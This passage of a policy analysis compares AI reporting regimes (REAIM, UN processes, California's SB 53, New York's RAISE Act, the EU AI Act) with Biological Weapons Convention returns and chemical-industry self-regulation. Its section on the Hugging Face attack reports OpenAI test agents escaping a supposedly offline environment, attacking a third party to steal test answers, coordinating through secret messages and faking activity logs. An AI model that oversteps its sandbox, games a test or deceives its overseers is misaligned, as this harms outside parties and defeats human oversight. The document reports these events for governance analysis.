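The other main series of commitments comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the 2024 Seoul summit, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 countries signed the joint declaration, and the United States and China both declined. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 85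 countries attended, while *Artificial Intelligence* (Ermert) reports 80. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026).

The A Coruña text would have governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that others can trace who was responsible. These records could be useful after an accident, but governments would not share them with one another.

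The fall from more than 60 endorsers to 35 also shows how fragile this kind of participation is. A country that doesn't sign the next REAIM document drops out of the count, which is harder to notice than a missing BWC return.

### What the UN has asked its members

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military context, according to UNIDIR (2025). The resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations printed governments' replies in an annex, and late replies are also online, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

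This request had some advantages over the BWC system. It went to every UN member, it had a deadline, and the UN staff who received the replies, unlike the BWC's support unit, had to analyse them for the report. However, only a minority of members replied. The UN had also asked for opinions on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, so a government could answer fully without mentioning any system its own forces use. And because the UN asked only once, nobody can compare answers from different years.

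The Assembly followed up in December 2025 with resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva and instructed UNODA to write a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the talks brought together states and non-governmental organisations from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN gathering on the subject. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, describes the talks as a possible step towards a permanent forum. It predicts difficulty because so many overlapping initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to agree on joint rules.

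Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate, older talks under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's review conference ended in November 2026 without a clear decision on whether binding negotiations would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Many more governments will vote for a resolution on these weapons than will sign a REAIM text. One such resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the title of a post by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but a country can vote for a resolution without disclosing anything about its own weapons.

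For civilian AI, the UN agreed in 2025 to create an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's experts assess existing research and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither collects regular reports from states. Governments also disagree about the UN's role as a host. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft affirming that the UN should bring countries together to discuss non-military AI, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

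### The safety institutes

Several governments have institutes like the UK's AISI. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network to link these institutes. China was not a founding member. Members have tested models together and published what they learned about testing methods.

This cooperation is more technical and practical than the UN's, but it mostly concerns companies' models. A government can belong to the network without disclosing anything about the AI that its army or intelligence services use. AISI's report on its own failed test is a partial exception, but membership does not require the other institutes to report theirs.

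### How the arrangements compare with the BWC

In 2013 a UN expert group on outer space drew up a test for confidence-building measures, which Puscas reproduces. Under the test, each measure should specify who should do what, why, when and how, and who will be able to confirm that they have done it. Most of the AI arrangements don't specify when something should be done or who can confirm it.

| Arrangement | States that joined or were eligible | States that reported on their own AI | Form and deadline | Reader | Help for small states |
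|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC returns, 2024 (for comparison) | 187 | 113, on biology | Both | No office for the contents | Training and a support unit |
| Political Declaration | 54 by March 2024 | Unknown, as there is no register | Neither | Other endorsers, informally | None in the text |
| REAIM, 2026 | 35 | No reports required | Neither | None | No permanent office |
| UN request for views | 193 | A minority replied, mostly with opinions | Deadline only | UN staff | No dedicated support unit |
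| UN panel and dialogue | 193 | No reports required | Neither | None for state reports | No reports to help with |
| Safety institute network | Nine and the EU at launch | Results mostly concern companies' models | Neither for state reports | Other institutes | Shared testing methods |

The Political Declaration repeats the four weaknesses that a reporting system can most easily avoid. It has no form, deadline, designated reader or office to help short-staffed governments. The BWC received few returns at first, even with a form and a deadline.

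The UN's request for views comes closest to a working reporting system, because it went to every government and someone read the answers. It would still need factual questions and an annual deadline. Existing proposals suggest some questions: which official approves military AI, what tests a system must pass, whether only humans can order a nuclear launch, and how many serious incidents occurred in the past year. A government could answer the first three without describing what any weapon can do. Other governments would probably most want the answer to the fourth, which would be much harder to give honestly.

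## What has changed where AI reporting became law?

Since January 2026, California law has required the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. New York and the European Union have passed similar laws. These laws make it harder for a developer to publish nothing, but they have done much less for incident reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

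There is little evidence so far of what these laws have changed. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU could not fine a developer of these models until August 2026, so most of the evidence below comes from a single year in California.

### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that covers their capability thresholds, their safeguards and who inside the company is responsible, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. They must review the framework every year.

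New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Illinois also has such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

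The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more information and the public less. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which saves it some paperwork.

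| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with over 10^25 operations |
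| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks |
| Reportable incidents | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | The same four | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
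| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, model reports and, from 2027, anonymised yearly information on incidents | Frameworks and model reports | Any published summaries |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

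The Californian fine is small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would pay 0.2 per cent of it for each violation. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions do. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. The EU's shortest deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

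Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries that outsiders don't see. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their own models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the rule, which calls for a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Under the EU's Code, a company gives the regulator, the AI Office, a fuller report on the model, its risks and its safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

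### What California's legislators took out

Many of the gaps in SB 53 result from deliberate compromises. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required the leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to have a way to shut their models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 without either requirement.

Legislators narrowed the second bill further before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports and made summaries of those assessments confidential.

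The same amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Whistleblower protections matter for accuracy because, without inspections, the people who work on a model are the most likely to notice a false report. New York's final law has no such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

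### The attack that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, with the models' usual safety filters off. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

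Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives details from a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research centre. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law might not cover the attack. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if the incident meets all of several conditions.

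| Condition | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably. Some agents faked their logs |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour | Probably. OpenAI was testing hacking in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was limited |

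Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The official also gave his view before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. The evidence of faked logs makes the first condition easier to meet, but the third would still be hard to prove. A developer has to judge whether an incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it must report the incident, but a regulator would want the report to make that same judgement.

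The office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, since a stolen laptop should not require a report to the state. But the government would learn less about the dangers of AI from dozens of stolen laptops than from one model that escapes from a test and attacks a third party. The law also did not cover similar incidents later disclosed at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

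New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better. But one of the two models had not been released, and the Act's duties are easier to apply to models already on the market.

Even when a developer must report an incident, the report may contain little information. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York requires the same information, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A developer could provide all of it in a paragraph. AISI's voluntary report on its own failed test gave other laboratories far more useful detail, including the number of runs and the mistakes in the set-up.

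California's form accepts reports from the public as well as developers, so Hugging Face could in principle have filed one itself. This helps when a model attacks an outsider but not when a failure stays inside the company.

### What the authorities have received and enforced

Neither California nor the AI Office seems to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. The Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) guide to SB 53 notes that California's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised information on incidents each year from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies had few incidents to report or illegally failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's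 privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that the company's framework required extra safeguards because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

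The dispute shows that a company can now be fined for ignoring its framework, whereas before 2026 it risked bad publicity. But the company still writes the text that a court would have to interpret, and it can gain from leaving that text vague.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He is seeking court orders, refunds and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). His choice of laws suggests that SB 53 offered him little help with the attack itself.

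The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the reporting system had not produced. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

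If the figure is right, an investigator with a subpoena learned more about how often these failures happened than the public had learned from OpenAI's announcements, though he still didn't get the details. OpenAI let the independent investigators, METR and Redwood, examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the right to set wider terms for such an investigation.

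### Who signed the EU's Code

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's list, as quoted on the site AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. The Commission is still adding names as it confirms them.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it thought other parts would harm innovation and objected to the copyright rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign that summer.

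Refusing to sign the Code is less serious than refusing to make a purely voluntary promise, because Meta and xAI must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do. Mistral, which promised a safety framework in Seoul but had not published one by the end of 2025, did sign. The Code may eventually lead the company to produce one, though outsiders might see only a summary.

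The Code also goes further than the American laws by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as an answer to the worry that companies evaluate their own models. There are exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It is unclear whether it will do so often, since it has had the power to fine these developers for only a few months.

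### Which faults has the law cured?

The clearest improvement should be in the timing of model reports. SB 53 requires companies to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A delay of three to six weeks, like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025, could now bring a fine. Companies can still argue about whether a release counts as a new frontier model.

The effect on participation is harder to see, because the leading American developers had already published frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law began to apply, and the Future of Life Institute attributes fuller frameworks from five companies in early 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. So the law seems to have led companies that were already publishing to publish more. California's main duties probably don't apply to several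 of the eight Seoul signatories without a proper framework, because the companies or the models they train are too small.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause even if that pledge had been in a document covered by the law. Readers would at least have known about the change and been able to judge the explanation, which is better than an unannounced edit.

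Accuracy has improved in law but not in practice. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Some exemption is necessary, because an honest researcher can be wrong about a model. But to enforce the ban, the attorney general needs evidence that a statement was false. The company holds most of that evidence, and California has no routine inspections like the OPCW's to obtain it.

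A broader defence of SB 53 is that it was only meant as a start. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. They acknowledge that California still needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. At present, disclosure by companies is much further along than checking by public bodies.

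### The case against compulsion

Critics of compulsory reporting can cite the four-item incident form as proof that a legal duty produces reports with little detail. A company's lawyers will provide what the statute requires and avoid sentences that could appear in a lawsuit. Frameworks carry a similar risk. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy alongside its new compliance framework, and a company that does this has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which carries no penalty.

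This is a good argument against forms that ask for little detail, but a weaker one against a legal duty to report, since a regulator can ask better questions. Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover how a developer detected an incident, how long the developer took to stop it and whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend letting agencies update these questions by regulation. New York's new office will have broad rulemaking powers, so it could try this first, though it will still have to use the statute's narrow definition of an incident.

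Narrow definitions are harder to fix. A broad category such as "any unexpected behaviour" would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, while a list of specific disasters would miss any that legislators did not foresee. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring less work per report when the law covers more events. A law could require a report that takes an hour to write for a wide range of events, including security failures that harm nobody, and require longer reports only for the worst cases. This seems right, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to decide whether the agents meant to deceive.

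The objection about candour is more serious. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack when it apparently had no duty to. Four months later it was in court, facing a complaint that cites the company's own count of its failures. Other developers may respond by investigating less thoroughly or writing less down. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public files, but it doesn't offer developers a waiver of penalties like the one pilots get for reporting promptly to NASA.

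So far the law does not seem to have stopped companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did so in the summer of 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The lawsuit came later, though, and its effect on candour may take a year or more to appear. Voluntary reporting can discourage candour too because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage, and confidential or combined reports would reduce it further.

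A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If a company must hand over any risk assessment it does but is not required to do one, the easiest way to comply is to do fewer. The law can address this by setting a minimum standard for the assessments.

Finally, the cost of compliance may hurt smaller firms. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require developers to monitor models for dangerous incidents during training and testing, and to tighten their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports concern that such rules would help OpenAI keep its lead, because rivals may not be able to afford them. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

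That concern applies much more to monitoring and security than to reporting, which costs much less. California has also done a lot to protect small companies. A California Assembly analysis describes a revenue threshold of $100 million, meant to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. As a result, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can train a frontier model while avoiding most of the law's duties. It must still report critical incidents, but it does not have to publish a framework.

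OpenAI's commercial interest does not make its proposal wrong. Eighteen days earlier, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which had been the victim of an attack by AI agents, had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Will the laws last?

California is already moving beyond reporting. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

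The Assure Act, a bill that was still only a proposal as of early December, would bring back a version of the audits that Newsom rejected. It would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Outside audits would address the lack of verification more directly than a longer reporting form.

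The federal government could undo some of this. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order cannot override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and California was still applying SB 53 in the autumn of 2026.

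The federal government's approach has been closer to voluntary reporting. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects a chance to pass one in early 2027, when the new Congress sits.

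A national law could replace the states' reporting systems with one of its own. New York's office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer might then file one report instead of several. Whether the public or the states learned more from that report would depend on how Congress defined an incident and who could read the report.

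In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not propose delaying the reporting duties for the most capable models.

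## Does the record of states under a treaty apply to AI companies?

The record applies to AI companies only in part. It is a poor guide to whether the leading developers will publish reports, because many of the states that didn't file had few officials and almost nothing to declare. It is more useful for predicting what developers will leave out, because the states most like these companies filed every year, and some still kept their most sensitive work out of their reports.

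### The argument and its premises

The case for drawing lessons from the BWC is an argument from analogy: two systems share some features, one of them turned out badly, so the other probably will too. In full, it runs:

- Both systems ask actors to report on themselves.
- Neither can compel anyone to report.
- Neither can check whether a report is true.
- Neither gives those who report much in return.
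- Under these conditions, states reported poorly for decades.
- AI companies will therefore probably report poorly too.

The Biological Weapons Convention and voluntary AI transparency both rely on self-reports, but outsiders can independently check some of what AI companies report. Anyone can pay to use a released model and see whether it behaves as its model report describes, whereas foreign officials can't freely enter a declared laboratory. However, outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally, or see how well it protects its model weights.

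The premise that nobody can compel a report was true of AI until recently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California can now fine a large developer that publishes no framework, though not one that openly weakens the framework it has. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) anticipated this path, judging that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models but might help build what formal regulation would need. The premise still holds for developers the new laws don't cover.

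Checking is weak in both systems, but weaker in the BWC. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern AI models while they are in use, argues that some assurances mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them, and that pure self-regulation has no such party. It adds that the second point is partly a matter of definition, because an industry that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors would no longer be purely self-regulating. METR's work at Anthropic falls between pure self-regulation and independent verification, since METR reached its own conclusions but could do the work only at Anthropic's invitation.

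Reporting helps a government learn about its own laboratories and lets a company advertise what its models can do. But neither gains much by admitting a weakness, so the premise that reporting brings little benefit to those who do it holds for the parts of a report that outsiders most need.

Whether states reported "poorly" depends on the measure. No more than half of them filed in any of the first 34 years. SIPRI (2026) found that 136 of 189 states parties (72 per cent) had filed at least once since 2020, but only 60 (32 per cent) had filed every year.

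Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would follow only if the shared conditions caused the poor reporting. The BWC's history gives reason to doubt that they caused low participation. States have never had an enforceable duty to file, a check on what they write or much of a reward, yet the participation rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent, so something else must explain most of the change. SIPRI argues that under-reporting comes less from political resistance than from a shortage of staff, the burden of paperwork and the loss of experienced officials, but UNIDIR's specialists consider unwillingness the bigger problem.

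The argument is much stronger for accuracy. The lack of any check clearly helped the Soviet Union file misleading returns for years, and the BWC still has no check.

### How companies differ from states

Frontier developers are few and have plenty of staff who can write a report. They also always have something to declare, unlike a small island state with no high-security laboratory. Both differences should raise participation. Their closest counterparts are the states with large research and defence programmes, which mostly file reliably. But the Soviet Union and the United States both filed reports that left out secret work. Frontier developers will probably report too, but their reports may also be incomplete.

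AI companies also have ample staff, so a missing report means something different for them than for a government. A government that lacks trained officials may start filing after a workshop. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no safety framework by June 2026, though they could surely write one, and training will not change a company's decision not to publish.

Companies also answer to customers, investors, courts and journalists, who give them reasons to publish something and to avoid outright lies. For example, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, which its August risk report had not acknowledged. US securities law punishes misleading statements in such filings, and this may have encouraged plain language. But METR had published its assessment five days before Anthropic amended the filing, so the duty to investors may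 not explain the disclosure.

Competition and liability, however, give AI companies a reason to be less candid, since a candid report can help a competitor or a plaintiff. Most states that file returns don't have this worry, because nobody can sue them over a return and few have biological secrets that a rival would want. The military powers are the exceptions, which again makes them the better comparison. This difference should make companies' reports vaguer without much changing their number.

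Outsiders also read AI companies' reports, while few of the officials who prepare BWC returns regularly look at other states' returns. Having readers should raise both participation and quality. A developer that skips a report can expect journalists to notice within days, and one that words a report misleadingly risks a public correction. But a company that expects hostile readers may also have its lawyers remove anything those readers could quote against it.

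A fixed yearly form would suit AI even less than it suits biology. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so a yearly form would describe some that it had already replaced. Publishing a report with each model avoids this problem, except for models that staff use long before release.

The questions also go out of date. Several people told Shearer and colleagues that the BWC forms still reflect the large state programmes of the Cold War, and that descriptions of research would now be more informative than details of laboratory space. California's law covers AI developers based on how much computing power they use in training, a measure that could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less. Companies can update their own reports without asking 188 other parties to agree, but this also lets them drop questions they would rather not answer.

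### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Companies have tried to govern themselves before, and researchers have studied one attempt in unusual detail. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

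*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. Every year, members assessed their own progress and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the industry association. No outside party had to verify the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI developer that sets its own capability thresholds and then reports whether it has kept to them is in much the same position.

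King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

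The finding that members improved more slowly is the least certain of these. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The study does support the conclusion that joining did not make firms clean up faster.

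Later work mostly agrees. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. One of their methods used the characteristics of a firm's other plants because, as an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join without directly affecting its emissions in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The draft used a smaller sample and found increases in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

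The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save about $180 million a year.

Perhaps the programme worked better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while extra emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. If so, voluntary promises by AI companies should work best on failures that hurt the company or that outsiders would notice anyway. They would do less to prevent weak security or careless internal testing, which outsiders rarely see until something goes wrong.

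From 2005 Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from a third party. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions from 821 plants. These results are surprising given Andrew King's argument, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures without measuring whether they work. Outside evaluation in AI could have the same weakness if evaluators only confirmed that a developer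 had followed a framework it wrote itself.

Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. The better reputation was presumably deserved in part, since accidents fell. But the programme may also have reassured people about pollution that it did nothing to reduce.

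These studies measured how companies behaved rather than how well they reported, so they apply more directly to safety frameworks than to incident reports. Their comparisons of members with non-members also depended on a US law that required factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable record, so researchers can't yet run the same test on developers that did and didn't sign the Seoul commitments.

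King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible Care is a single case, and they contrast it with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw a few companies that competed little with one another, and it could turn to a regulator with real power. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. There are also only a few frontier AI companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

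### One treaty, perhaps chosen because it failed

The choice of the BWC may bias the comparison, because someone who wants to warn against voluntary reporting is likely to pick a treaty with a poor reporting record. The treaty's 189 states parties also all work under the same rules, so they are not 189 separate tests of voluntary reporting. Comparing them can help show which states file reports, but not how a better-designed system would have done.

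*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines a wider set of cases, five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. It concludes that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. But it looked for a case of non-compliance in each arrangement and found at least an accusation in all five, including the three with inspectors. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 because an opposition group exposed it, although inspectors could then go in and confirm a violation. Because the paper searched for failures, its cases can show how these arrangements fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

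A fairer test would include every voluntary reporting system, good and bad. Results in other fields vary widely, so voluntary reporting is not bound to be poor. Safety reporting by American pilots has flourished, while a cybersecurity programme lost most of its participants.

The reports that states send the UN under Security Council Resolution 1540 provide another comparison. SIPRI's figures show how participation falls after the first report:

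| What UN members sent | States | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| The initial report, which is obligatory | 185 | 96% |
| Additional information | 124 | 64% |
| A national action plan | 38 | 20% |

This is hardly independent evidence, because the same governments and often the same officials handle both sets of reports. But it does suggest that a single report is much easier to obtain than continued reporting. A safety framework is a one-off publication, so the number of Seoul signatories that have one may overstate how many will keep reporting on what they do.

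The bias could also go the other way, making voluntary systems look better than they usually are. The BWC's reporting system has lasted almost forty years, while systems that collapsed early leave fewer records and attract fewer studies.

### The hopeful reading

An optimist could reach the opposite conclusion from the BWC's figures. Annual returns rose from 17 to 113 with no legal duty, no penalty and very little money. Most of that growth came after 2001, when talks on a verification protocol collapsed, so states did not need a binding deal to report more. More returns also arrive on time, and far fewer states have never filed.

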